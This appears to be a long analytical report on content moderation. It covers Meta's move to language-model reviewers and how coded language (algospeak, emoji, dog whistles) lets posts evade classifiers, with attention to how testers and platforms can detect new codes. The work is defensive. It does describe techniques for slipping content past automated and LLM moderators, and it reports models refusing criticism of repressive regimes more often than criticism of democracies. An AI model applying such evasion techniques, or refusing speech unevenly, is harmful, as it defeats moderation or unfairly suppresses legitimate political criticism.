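The best-known workload figure comes from a 2020 report, cited by Schneider and Rizoiu, that put the daily load at 600 to 800 items per moderator. Over an eight-hour shift, that is 75 to 100 items an hour, or 36 to 48 seconds each, so the 60 an hour in the example is fairly slow. Major platforms don't seem to have published a comparable figure for 2025 or 2026.

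Meta's moderation staff for the European Union fell by nearly a quarter, from about 7,700 in a report published in March 2026 to about 5,900 in the next, which covers the first half of the year, according to Social Media Today. The reports don't cover Meta's worldwide workforce. Lykouris and Weng note that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers worldwide and 60 billion posts a month in 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

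TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions were later confirmed as accurate. If both percentages apply to all 112 million removals, the automated systems made about 2.5 million wrong decisions in six months, and people still had to handle about 7 million items. Neither percentage measures how much violating content both the software and the reviewers missed.

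### Language models take over

A company can use large language models to reduce the backlog of posts awaiting review, because it can add capacity in minutes and the software doesn't get tired. On 19 March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* reported that Meta would rely less on contractors such as Accenture and more on systems built on these models.

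By June, AI had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta planned for AI to handle 90% of tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Hutchinson's (2026) *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* cites Axios for Meta's own statement that AI did 50% of its content review. Replacing 90% of staff, as that title describes, would be a much larger change than automating 90% of tasks for some types of content, and Meta doesn't appear to have said whether it has reached either figure.

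Money is a large part of the motive for replacing human reviewers with AI. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Financial Times report, puts the expected savings at billions of dollars a year. If a reviewer costs $15 an hour and handles 60 items in that time, each review costs 25 cents. The UNIVID system can check a video for less than a fiftieth of a cent. A general-purpose model that reads a long policy for every post would cost more than that, but it could cost many times more and still be cheaper than a human review.

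Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) also argues that AI improves the quality of enforcement. In early tests, the new systems caught more than twice as much violating adult solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. If they work well in most of those languages, they would solve the staffing problem of the two-person language queue.

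These are impressive results, but Meta chose which ones to publish and didn't give the sample sizes or the recall. Catching twice as much as people did could mean catching 80% of the violating content or 8%. Language models have had more mixed results in independent tests. They caught far more hate than Twitch's AutoMod, but GPT-5.1 couldn't find most of the hateful tweets from an ordinary day without wrongly flagging a large number of others.

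Meta says people still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the highest-impact decisions, such as final appeals against disabled accounts. Some who have done the work think that isn't enough. Burne (2026) reports a former trainer's view that human reviewers remain essential, in *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*.

### The Oversight Board's work in 2026

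The Oversight Board, an independent body of experts that makes binding decisions on individual Meta moderation cases, has broadly welcomed the change but asked for evidence. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, their response to the March announcement, Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues hoped for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and less exposure of reviewers to harmful content. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish the results of its tests and red-teaming.

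In July, the Board published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study of models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the models refused requests to criticize repressive regimes more than twice as often as requests to criticize more democratic ones. The study tested what models would write, not how they moderate, so it can't show that a model reviewer would delete such criticism, but it does give a reason to check.

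The Board opened a larger inquiry on 1 October with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It has had early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system, and it asked the public how companies should test such systems and when they should pass cases to human reviewers. The Board intends its guidance for the whole industry but had not published it by early December.

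### When the reviewer has the same blind spots

A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. A language model that reviews a classifier's decisions may have learned from similar data, or even be a larger version of the same model, so a bypass that fools the classifier could also fool the language model.

Suppose a classifier misses 1,000 forbidden posts that use a bypass, and a language model that normally misses 10% of forbidden posts rechecks them. The model would catch about 900 if the two systems' mistakes were unrelated, but it might catch only 200 if the bypass works on both. Both systems would then have passed the other 800, and the platform could easily take that as confirmation that those posts were harmless.

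The risk extends across companies. Speakers on a June 2025 panel, summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025), pointed out that a handful of developers build the models that many smaller services use. Mindgard's image technique worked on both ChatGPT and Grok, which come from different companies. That case involved image generators, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often a platform's classifier and its model reviewer miss the same posts.

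Such overlap is likely in coded language. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that tracks online antisemitism, told the Oversight Board that neutral-looking words and symbols can make hateful posts appear harmless without enough context. It cites a video that celebrates the Holocaust and refers to Jews with an emoji whose name sounds similar. Meta says its new systems interpret fast-changing code words, emoji meanings and slang better than the old ones. Both could be right, since a model may detect thousands of established codes and still miss one invented last week.

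Human reviewers also miss new codes, so replacing them with models isn't necessarily a loss. But people in a varied group miss different codes, and one reviewer who recognises a term can tell the rest. If models make most of the decisions, the next classifier may also be trained on their labels, and it would then learn their mistakes, as with self-labelling.

An operator can measure the overlap with fairly little effort by running the language model on forbidden posts that people found and the classifier missed. If the model misses 10% of forbidden posts in general but 80% of these, it is a poor check on that classifier. A model from another developer might do better, though it could have been trained on much of the same text.

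The platform also has to decide what its remaining reviewers should read. If a bypass accounts for one post in 1,000, a reviewer who checks 480 randomly chosen posts in a shift has only about a 38% chance of seeing even one example. Posts that users reported but both systems approved are a better place to look, because at least one person has already objected to each one.

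## How coded language is made and how it changes

Human reviewers and language models can both miss a new code, but its intended readers have to understand it, which limits how well the writer can hide the meaning. The limit is tightest for algospeak, because many of its readers are strangers who have to work out the message without being told the code.

### Codes that strangers can guess and codes they have to learn

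*Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak* (Fillies and Paschke, 2024) sorts published examples of algospeak into seven strategies. Two are kinds of respelling, and counting them as one leaves six basic operations: altered spelling, sound-alikes, abbreviation, emoji, paraphrase, and ordinary words with a new meaning.

Respelling leaves most of a word in place, so a reader will recognise "p0l1ce" at once. A sound-alike such as "seggs" for "sex" may take a moment longer, but anyone who says it aloud will understand it. The writer and reader don't need to have agreed on anything beforehand. These codes also tend to be easy for software to recognise, because people reuse the same few substitutions.

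An abbreviation keeps less of the original word. Chinese video makers often replace a character with the first letter of its romanized spelling. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, gives the example of the letter "s" followed by the character for "person", which could mean "kill a person" or "dead person" depending on the rest of the caption.

Some coded language is easier for outsiders to guess than others. Most people would understand a picture of a syringe as a vaccine, but few would guess that a carrot meant the same thing. Paraphrases also vary in how much context they need. "Unalive" for "dead" needs almost none. Some Chinese creators call the police "Uncle Hat", which a stranger could probably work out in the middle of a crime story.

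Coded language gives outsiders the fewest clues when it reuses an ordinary word. On TikTok, "accountant" can mean a sex worker. Nothing in the word points to that meaning, and real accountants use it too, so readers have to know the convention or infer the meaning from the rest of the post.

The rest of a post often makes a coded term much easier to interpret. When Fillies and Paschke gave GPT-4, a 2023 language model, algospeak terms on their own, it recovered the meaning of 79.4% of them. With an example sentence for each term, it recovered 98.5%. The terms were already well known, though, and many of them may have been in GPT-4's training data.

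Creators can also hide meaning outside the text. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) classifies the ways TikTok users manipulate writing, speech and video together. A creator might whisper a risky word or replace it with a gesture. A classifier that reads only captions would miss both.

People have to teach a coded term to new users, and moderators can often read the explanation too, whether it appears in a group's rules or in a reply to a confused newcomer. If the term catches on, journalists explain it to a wider audience. By then, strangers can understand it without help, and the next generation of classifiers can recognize it.

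### The trade-off between hiding and being understood

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure what writers give up when they alter more of a message. They expected both detection by a classifier and understanding by readers to fall as the number of altered words rose. They modelled each with a logistic curve, which stays high at first, then drops and levels off near zero:

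share = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − m)))

Here d is the number of altered words, m is the number at which the share has fallen to half, and k sets how steeply it falls. Readers who share more background with the writer can follow more heavily altered text, so their m is higher.

The researchers wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long. GPT-4o picked the six words in each statement that most strongly marked it as misinformation. A researcher then altered these words, starting with the most important, until about 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the statement had changed. Applying seven strategies at these five levels to the 20 statements produced 700 items.

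Seven language models took two tests. In the detection test, each model judged whether statements contained misinformation. In the understanding test, each model tried to restore the altered words. The table gives the halfway points for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Operation | Altered words at which it missed half the statements | Altered words at which understanding fell to half |
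|---|---|---|
| Code words (ordinary words with a new meaning) | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Respelling that produces another word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.76 |
| Sound-alikes | More than 5 | More than 5 |
| Respelling that produces a non-word | More than 5 | More than 5 |

Code words helped statements escape detection, but they also hid the meaning from readers. With a single code word, the model could restore the original only about 40% of the time. With up to four, 80% of the statements escaped detection. By contrast, the model could restore most words respelled as non-words at every level, but it still flagged over 80% of the statements at the highest level.

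The exact numbers are uncertain. An appendix to the paper gives 3.7 instead of 2.7 for detecting code words, but both figures are far above 0.85. The logistic curve fitted both sets of code-word results closely, but most of the other results on understanding only roughly.

To a reader who knows only what GPT-4o-mini knows, a message in code words therefore becomes unreadable well before it is safe from detection. Understanding clearly outlasts detection within the tested range in only one row of the table, and there by less than half a word. Algospeak would hardly be worth using if human readers were like this model, but they have often seen the code before and so may understand messages that the model cannot.

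Suppose some readers know enough of a code to follow a statement until about four of its words have changed (m = 4 and k = 1.5). The detection rates below are rounded values from GPT-4o-mini's curve for code words. The last column is the share of readers who understand multiplied by the share of statements the classifier misses.

| Code words in the statement | Detected by the classifier | Understood by these readers | Understood and undetected |
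|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 99% | 7% |
| 2 | 74% | 95% | 25% |
| 3 | 39% | 82% | 50% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% | 44% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% | 18% |

A writer who wants to reach as many of these readers as possible would stop at about three code words. A fourth would make the writer safer, but not by enough to outweigh the readers lost. Strangers would be lost after one or two.

Fillies and colleagues argue that moderation benefits when people move from loose paraphrase to more formal codes, because they must then invent and teach the code, and newcomers struggle to join in. This argument makes sense for a misinformation campaign, which needs a large audience, but it is less reassuring about a closed group that doesn't want newcomers.

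### How far to trust the experiment

The biggest limitation is that the study used language models in place of human readers. Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments with people can confirm the results on understanding. The test was also strict, since a model's restored words had to be at least 95% similar to the originals. Someone can understand a paraphrase without guessing which word it replaced, so the 0.76 figure probably makes paraphrase look much more obscure than it is.

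A different problem with the detection test is that replacing the three most important words in a false claim about masks with unrelated words may produce nonsense. A model that finds no misinformation in the result has failed to decode it, but hasn't clearly misjudged the text as written. A real post would usually come with other clues, such as the group it appeared in, the replies and the writer's earlier posts.

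The statements were all in English and about COVID-19, and a researcher made the alterations instead of collecting them from real posts. Tests on hate speech or drug sales might give different results.

Across all seven models, detection fell steadily as alteration increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and understanding fell steadily in 33. The models are now out of date, and newer ones have probably learned more of the established codes, but a code that a researcher has just made up would not be in their training data. General ability also did not help much with code words in this test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, two of the more capable models, began to miss half the statements after about 1.7 code words, earlier than the small models did.

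### Banned hashtags on Instagram

After a press exposé, Instagram stopped returning search results for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders. In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had then respelled the banned tags, for example by repeating a letter.

Respelling suited users because strangers find posts through hashtags, so a variant has to be close enough to the original for someone to guess or recognise it. An arbitrary code word would have been harder to ban, but newcomers would not have known to search for it.

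Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), a summary of the study, reports that posts under the variants discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider eating-disorder community. Its full title adds that banning words makes things worse, but this comparison can't show that. The people who switched to variants after a ban may have been the most unwell to begin with, and nobody knows what they would have posted if the original tags had not been banned.

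There is also evidence that weak moderation does harm. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok. Users on all three expressed concerns and sought support in similar ways, but weaker moderation on Twitter/X allowed toxic echo chambers to form and amplify pro-anorexia messages. The platforms differ in many other ways, so moderation may not explain all of this, but the comparison gives reason to doubt that simply lifting the bans would have helped.

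The Georgia Tech researchers proposed that Instagram could leave the tags searchable but put links to help organisations on the results page, or suggest recovery-related terms in the search box. Users would then have less reason to invent variants, and people looking for harmful posts would see an offer of help first.

Some users later stopped using hashtags and any other text that would connect their posts with eating disorders, as *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes. A text classifier then has no coded terms to detect, and the platform must judge the images, many of which don't clearly promote an eating disorder. The drawback for these users is that strangers can no longer find them by searching.

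### Operation Google

In September 2016, Google announced machine-learning software to detect online abuse. On 22 September, in a thread on the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, users urged others to sabotage it by replacing racial and antisemitic slurs with company names such as Google and Skype. If a classifier learned to block the new slurs, it would also block people who were only talking about the companies.

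*Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of the board, found that "Google" appeared there that day at over five times its normal rate and "Skype" at almost double. By 26 September the burst was over, though both words stayed somewhat more common than before. Use of the original slurs did not noticeably change, so the board seems to have added the code to its vocabulary without replacing the slurs.

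Measured by hashtag use, the campaign was very small on Twitter. On its busiest day there, its most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of 3 million tweets. Those tweets were a 1% sample, so the true total was perhaps 500. Press coverage had made the campaign seem much larger.

Counting hashtags misses people who used the code words without a hashtag. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, collected tweets containing the code words and found that hateful uses peaked around 4 October, after the burst on 4chan had faded. They labelled 1,999 tweets by hand and trained a simple classifier to separate hateful uses from others. It caught 83% of the hateful tweets but also flagged 25% of the rest.

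The sample was built to be about half hateful, but most people who mention Skype mean the video-call service. If 1% of tweets with these words were hateful, the classifier would flag about 2,540 of every 10,000, and only 83 of those flags would be correct. The sabotage would have partly worked, because the platform would have to let the code through or block many ordinary tweets.

Better use of context could reduce these errors. Many of the hateful tweets contained several code words, or other symbols that antisemites use to mark out Jews. But some people used the code words to argue back. One tweet told a racist user that everyone now knew what the words meant and that their account wouldn't last. Magu and colleagues labelled it not hateful, but a filter that simply translated the code words into slurs might well have blocked it.

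### The carrot emoji

In September 2022, the BBC's *Anti-vax groups use carrot emojis to hide Facebook posts* reported that members of some Facebook groups used a carrot emoji in place of the word "vaccine". They shared unverified stories of vaccines injuring or killing people. One group had over 250,000 members, and its rules required them to use code words for everything.

The group had too many members for the code to stay secret. Marc Owen Jones, a disinformation researcher who had been invited to join, was confused at first, then worked out the code from posts about relatives who had died soon after a "carrot". But the code only had to get past Facebook's software, which, according to the BBC, tends to focus on words. Tests by Kirk and colleagues had shown the year before that hate-speech classifiers handled emoji poorly.

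It isn't clear how much the carrot helped. Hearing (2022), in *Facebook groups are using the carrot emoji to hide anti-vax content*, reports that the group's organisers said they deleted any post likely to attract Facebook's "AI censors", even if they agreed with it. In effect, they moderated the group more strictly than Facebook did. Members also used cupcakes and shot glasses to mean the vaccine, and Jones told Gizmodo it was another question whether the carrot was what had evaded the censors. Nobody outside Facebook could compare the same posts with and without the emoji.

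Meta removed the groups after the BBC alerted it, but they later reappeared in the BBC's searches. One group had lasted more than a year even though its written rules made the code easy for a person to find. An analyst who searched for groups that tell members to avoid certain words might have found it much sooner, whichever emoji its members used.

### People who expect unfair removal

Much algospeak is lawful and breaks no platform rule, though pro-anorexia tags and coded slurs get most of the press attention. Sex educators write "seggs", and people who have lost a friend to suicide write "unalive". Survivors of sexual assault, LGBTQ+ people and campaigners against racism also use codes when they discuss their own lives. Zhao cites earlier interviews in which TikTok creators said they were trying to get past moderation they considered inconsistent and biased.

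Such people have some reason to worry. In the HateCheck tests, Perspective flagged most sentences that rejected hate, and Twitch's AutoMod blocked nearly all the empowering statements that used sensitive words. A creator who has lost a video to a mistake like that may start altering words, whether or not those words caused the removal.

Zhao studied how common this is in 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels whose Chinese creators retell the plots of films, a genre that often involves killing. At least 73 of the channels also post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually to a much larger audience, so they probably write their captions with Douyin in mind. Zhao found at least one altered word in 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos. The true totals are higher, because Zhao counted only words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters.

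Creators altered 5.5% of words about killing, 4.3% of those about poison and drugs, and 3.5% of those about weapons. They also altered words such as "first" and "most" about 10,000 times. Chinese law bans absolute claims like these in advertising, although the creators were summarizing films, not advertising.

Creators lose little by making these alterations, because the narrator still says the original word aloud and viewers understand it however strange the caption looks. Readers of a coded text post don't hear the word, so disguising it is much more likely to confuse them.

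It is less clear that the alterations achieved anything. Zhao restored the original words in a 5% sample of the captions and ran the sample through two commercial tools that creators use to check for risky terms. The tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, and also flagged many that creators had left alone. A Douyin vice president has said that the restrictions on wording apply only to e-commerce and that many circulating lists of banned words are based on rumours. Douyin also claims it can recognise altered forms of forbidden words. If both statements are true, the creators are altering permitted words, and Douyin's system could recognise the altered forms anyway.

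Zhao concludes that algospeak depends on what users believe about moderation, not on what platforms remove. The evidence is indirect because the commercial tools aren't Douyin's own classifier, Douyin has an interest in seeming lenient, and Zhao could not see which videos it had suppressed. But the creators' inconsistency fits the conclusion. They left words about killing unaltered more than 94% of the time, which would be strange if a platform they depended on reliably punished those words.

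Alteration rates were 1.3 percentage points lower overall in the 498 videos with embedded adverts, after adjusting for caption length and audience, whereas Zhao had expected creators to be more cautious when a sponsor was paying. Creators did alter words such as "first" and "most" more often in these videos, at 3.0% compared with 2.2% in other videos that the same channels posted that day. The advertising law does apply to adverts, so creators seem to have been more careful where the rule was clear.

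Some subjects, including China's leader and LGBTQ+ topics, hardly appear in Zhao's list of altered words. Zhao suspects that creators avoid these subjects completely because the penalties could be severe. The strictest rules may therefore lead people to avoid a subject instead of using code for it, so counting codes doesn't reveal everything that people are afraid to say.

### What a code is evidence of

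Someone who writes in code probably expects trouble for writing plainly. The use of code is good evidence of what the writer believes about moderation, but usually weak evidence that the post breaks a rule.

On the hypothetical platform with 10 million posts a day, 10,000 posts violate the rules. Suppose 20% of those use coded language, compared with 5% of permitted posts. A coded post is then about four times as likely as the average post to violate a rule. But the platform would receive 2,000 coded posts that violate the rules and 499,500 that don't, so only about one coded post in 250 would be a violation. Automatically removing all coded posts would seriously harm the people the rules are supposed to protect.

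The proportion varies widely from code to code. Almost anyone might write "unalive", whereas a slur that a hate campaign invented is much stronger evidence, at least until critics and journalists start quoting it. A platform can estimate the proportion by having reviewers who know the code read 200 random posts that contain it. It would need to repeat this periodically, because a code's users change as it spreads.

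For most codes, it makes more sense to translate the post and apply the same rule as for plain words than to block the code itself. The rule would still prohibit a coded threat and permit a coded account of surviving an assault. If a platform removes harmless posts because they contain "unalive", it confirms what their writers already believed about its moderation and gives them reason to invent another word.

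## Whether testers can anticipate coded language

Users keep inventing codes, and a red team can try to keep up with them in three ways. It can predict the operation that users will apply, such as replacing a word with an emoji, and testers do this fairly well. It can try to predict the substitute itself, such as the carrot that stood for vaccines, but testers can hardly predict arbitrary substitutes at all. It can also wait for users to choose a code and try to recognise it within days of its first use, which is harder than predicting operations but easier than predicting arbitrary substitutes.

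### Predicting the operation

Most coded language comes from a limited set of operations, and the same ones appear on different platforms and in different languages. A red team can therefore apply them to the words its policy covers before any user does. Applying ten operations to fifty sensitive words, with five versions of each combination, produces 2,500 test items. Software can generate these and run them against the classifier in an afternoon. Engineers can then retrain the classifier on the items it misses.

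This works only for operations on the team's list, and it is easy to leave one out, as happened with the hate-speech classifier that failed on emoji after four rounds of text attacks. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tried to make a complete list. They started from six older taxonomies and linguistic theory, added a class for anything in their sample posts that didn't fit, and stopped when a fresh set of 300 posts needed no new class. Their taxonomy has 11 classes of operation, divided into 33 narrower ones. It sorts codes by how a reader recovers the meaning, regardless of subject or motive. Besides respelling, sound-alikes and emoji, it includes ciphers, blends of two words, nicknames for particular people or companies, and translation.

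The researchers then tested whether the list helps language models notice coded language. Two annotators read 1,400 TikTok captions from spring 2026 and 600 Bluesky posts from the preceding autumn and winter, and found coded language in 44.8% of them. Three language models judged the same posts under six prompts. One prompt contained the new taxonomy, four had older ones, and one had none.

| Model | Taxonomy in the prompt | Accuracy | F1, averaged over coded and plain posts | Recall on coded posts | Precision on coded posts |
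|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 78.5% | 0.771 | 60.3% | 87.9% |
| | Best older one | 80.5% | 0.796 | 66.0% | 87.6% |
| | New | 84.3% | 0.839 | 77.2% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 82.2% | 0.816 | 71.9% | 86.1% |
| | Best older one | 82.3% | 0.817 | 72.9% | 85.4% |
| | New | 83.2% | 0.830 | 80.2% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 | None | 79.8% | 0.790 | 66.9% | 84.8% |
| | Best older one | 80.7% | 0.800 | 69.2% | 84.9% |
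| | New | 82.8% | 0.822 | 73.4% | 86.0% |

The new taxonomy gave the best accuracy with every model, mostly because the models missed fewer coded posts. An incomplete taxonomy can be worse than none, since two of the older ones made GPT-5.4 less accurate.

In this sample, GPT-5.4 found about 150 more coded posts with the new taxonomy than with none, and wrongly flagged about 36 more plain ones. That is a good trade-off when nearly half the posts are coded, as they were here. If only 5% of a platform's posts were coded and the error rates stayed the same, the model would find about 8,500 more coded posts in a million and wrongly flag about 31,000 more plain ones. Firoozfar and colleagues suggest using the taxonomy for early screening and warn against using it for automatic removal.

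Part of the gain may have little to do with the operations. Removing any one class from GPT-5.4's prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points. Removing the class for translation and changes of script lowered it by 2.4 points, or about 48 posts, although only 10 posts in the sample used that operation. At least 38 of the 48 must therefore have some other cause, such as the model's sensitivity to the wording of a prompt. Those 38 posts account for 1.9 points, half of the new taxonomy's lead over the best older one.

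The experiment also wasn't designed to test models on new codes. The researchers found part of the sample by searching for terms from earlier studies, and they give no separate score for codes the models had never seen. But with the new taxonomy, GPT-5.4 found 95% of the posts that used ciphers and 94% of those with altered spelling, but only 71% of those that gave an ordinary word or sign a new meaning, the lowest figure for any of the 11 classes. Two simple classifiers, trained on posts found with some search terms and tested on posts found with others, were right only 68% of the time. Answering "no code" every time would have scored 55%.

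In the sample, 14.8% of the 1,737 codes combined two or more operations. Some codes that look new are therefore combinations of old operations, and a tester could generate such combinations in advance.

The operations also work in Chinese. The researchers ran the same prompts, without adapting them, on 800 Chinese Google Maps reviews that Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected for *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*. The new taxonomy again beat the older ones. Compared with using no taxonomy, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 58% to 70% and Sonnet 4.6's from 72% to 81%, which are larger gains than in English.

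Software that generates test items may still produce a different mix of operations from the one people use. Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, had two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama-3, produce over 58,000 examples of slang and compared them with a dictionary of slang that people use. The dictionary is fairly evenly balanced between newly coined words and existing words with new meanings, while the models' examples were heavily skewed towards coined words. In *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), language models playing users of a moderated platform relied on hints and analogies and rarely invented specialised code words. A red team that leaves the mix to such software will be badly prepared for ordinary words with new meanings, so it should set the mix itself.

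### Predicting the substitute

Suppose a policy forbids a certain six-letter word, and each letter has two symbols that look like it. That gives 3⁶ − 1 = 728 altered spellings. If users can also put a dot in any of the five gaps between letters, the total rises to 729 × 2⁵ − 1 = 23,327. Users may settle on three of these, but testers don't have to guess which, because a short program can turn every altered spelling back into the original word by removing the dots and replacing the symbols with letters.

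If users choose an ordinary noun instead, there may be only 5,000 candidates, but no program can turn the noun back into the forbidden word. Suppose users settle on three nouns and the team lists 100 guesses. If the guesses are no better than chance, the list has about a 6% chance of containing at least one of the three. Blocking all 100 would also remove many ordinary posts. If each noun appears in one post in 2,000, a platform with 10 million posts a day would block up to 500,000 of them daily.

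The same difficulty arises with dog whistles, expressions that sound harmless to the public but have a second, often hateful, meaning for insiders. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* that nobody can determine a dog whistle's meaning from its form alone, whereas most openly hateful language is clear from the words. If the link between word and meaning is purely conventional, a tester cannot predict it from the text.

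People's choices are not completely random, though. In English slang, "ice" can mean "to kill", and its association with cold bodies makes it a more likely choice than "spoon". In *A Computational Framework for Slang Generation*, Sun, Zemel and Xu (2021) tested how well such associations can predict which words people choose. They trained a model on slang recorded before 1960. For each slang meaning that first appeared in the 1960s, they had the model rank 6,540 words by how likely people were to have chosen them. They then added the 1960s slang to the training data and repeated the test for the 1970s, continuing decade by decade up to the 2000s.

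In every decade, the model ranked the word people chose above another word picked at random 75% to 79% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. But at 77%, an average of about 1,500 of the 6,540 words still rank above the right one. In two examples the researchers give from their tests, the right word came 96th and 296th, so a list of 100 guesses would have included only one of them.

A red team would have a harder task than the model in the experiment, which received an exact definition of the new meaning and only had to consider words that the dictionary records as slang. In a separate test on the same dictionary, the score was 80% for words with other slang meanings in the training data and 68% for words with none. An innocent noun that nobody has used as code before belongs in the second group.

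Slang speakers in the 1960s also weren't trying to get past a classifier. If a platform blocked the most likely substitutes, users would notice and choose less likely ones, so using the predictions this way would make them less accurate. Researchers have not given up on prediction. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* that their collection of 16,550 examples could help researchers find ways to predict new dog whistles from old ones.

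Even poor guesses can be useful if the team monitors the guessed words instead of blocking them. Monitoring 100 nouns for a sudden change in who uses them takes little work and removes nobody's posts. The team is then trying to recognise the code early rather than relying on prediction.

### Recognising a new code soon after it appears

In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) tested whether software can use known dog whistles to find others. They gave it a fifth of the dog whistles in a collection of posts and had it search for the rest. Their own method, EarShot, looks for posts close in meaning to those that contain the known terms. A narrower version then keeps only the posts that look hateful and extracts their keywords. A broader version has a language model list every dog whistle it can find in the posts.

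The researchers used about 16,000 Reddit posts, each containing a dog whistle, 300,000 posts from the far-right network Gab, and 7 million tweets. The table gives each version's best result on a score that favours precision.

| Posts | Cautious version: precision | Cautious version: recall | Broader version: precision | Broader version: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 14.9% | 13.5% | 20.3% | 56.3% |
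| Gab | 14.8% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Twitter | 10.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 60.3% |

On Twitter, the broader version found 60% of the hidden terms, but fewer than one in a hundred of its suggestions were right. There were about 140 terms to find, so it found roughly 80 of them among 9,000 suggestions. At five minutes per suggestion, a team of ten analysts would need nine or ten working days to check them all. That is a lot of work but not unreasonable, because the team judges each term only once, while moderators must judge every post.

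Real traffic would be harder to search than these tweets, a seventh of which contained a dog whistle, far more than on an ordinary day. The best systems also tended to find older, well-known terms and miss recent ones, and no method found any emoji. The language models may have already seen many of the hidden terms in training.

On the other hand, the scoring may undercount successes. A suggestion counted as right only if it was on the researchers' reference list, so a real dog whistle missing from the list would have counted as a mistake. The language models were also small and are now out of date. The experiment shows that searching from known codes can find others, but not how quickly the same search would find a newly invented one.

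Criminals often improvise euphemisms while they are talking. A watch list is little use against these, because the speakers may never use the same term again. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *Impromptu Cybercrime Euphemism Detection* that methods built for established euphemisms fail on improvised ones. Their own method relies much more on the surrounding text.

### Words newer than the model

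A language model can know an established code from its training data, so a fair test needs words that appeared later. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) came close to this by testing 20 models on 341 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differed only in that one used a word or meaning that became current between 2020 and 2023. Both sentences meant the same thing, so a model should have given the same answer about whether they were hateful. Six of the 20 models changed their answer in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9% and Perspective in 3%.

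The new words included "doomscrolling" and "long covid", which nobody invented to fool a classifier, so deliberate codes might cause more errors. Many of the words were also older than the models. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so its 9% error rate can't be the rate for words absent from that data.

The same study tested the models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60 over those years, and most other models also got worse. Most of GPT-4o's decline probably came from a drop in the share of hateful posts in the data, which lowers precision and therefore F1 even if a model's error rates stay the same. That share fell from about 50% to 29%, judging by the scores of one model that labelled every post harmless. With its 2017 error rates, GPT-4o would have scored about 0.63 in 2022, so changes in language or subject can explain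 only a small part of the fall.

The 20 models included the four versions of the classifier that Vidgen and colleagues had trained in successive attack rounds. The three later versions were trained on more invented attacks, but averaged over the six years, they did no better than the first on these Reddit posts, which were written afterwards.

### Evidence outside the text

A sudden switch to an unrelated word leaves nothing in the text for analysts to recognize, so they need other evidence. A jailbreak that changes gradually still contains some familiar wording.

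| Evidence | What it can reveal | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | Respelling, sound-alikes, ciphers and new mixtures of these | An ordinary word has a new meaning |
| The surrounding conversation | Replies that explain the code, group rules, other codes nearby | The post stands alone, or everyone already knows the code |
| Account behaviour | Accounts with past violations adopting the same word together | A news story makes everyone use the word |
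| User reports | The meaning, from someone who understood it | Only sympathisers see the post |

Account behaviour can expose a code before anyone at the platform knows what it means. Suppose 10,000 accounts use a certain noun each week, and about 100 of them have had hateful posts removed. If the 100 rises to 400 one week while the total barely changes, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and an analyst who reads some of the posts may work out the meaning in minutes. But a platform that watches 50,000 words will see many such jumps, most with innocent causes, so a jump justifies reading the posts before deciding whether to remove any.

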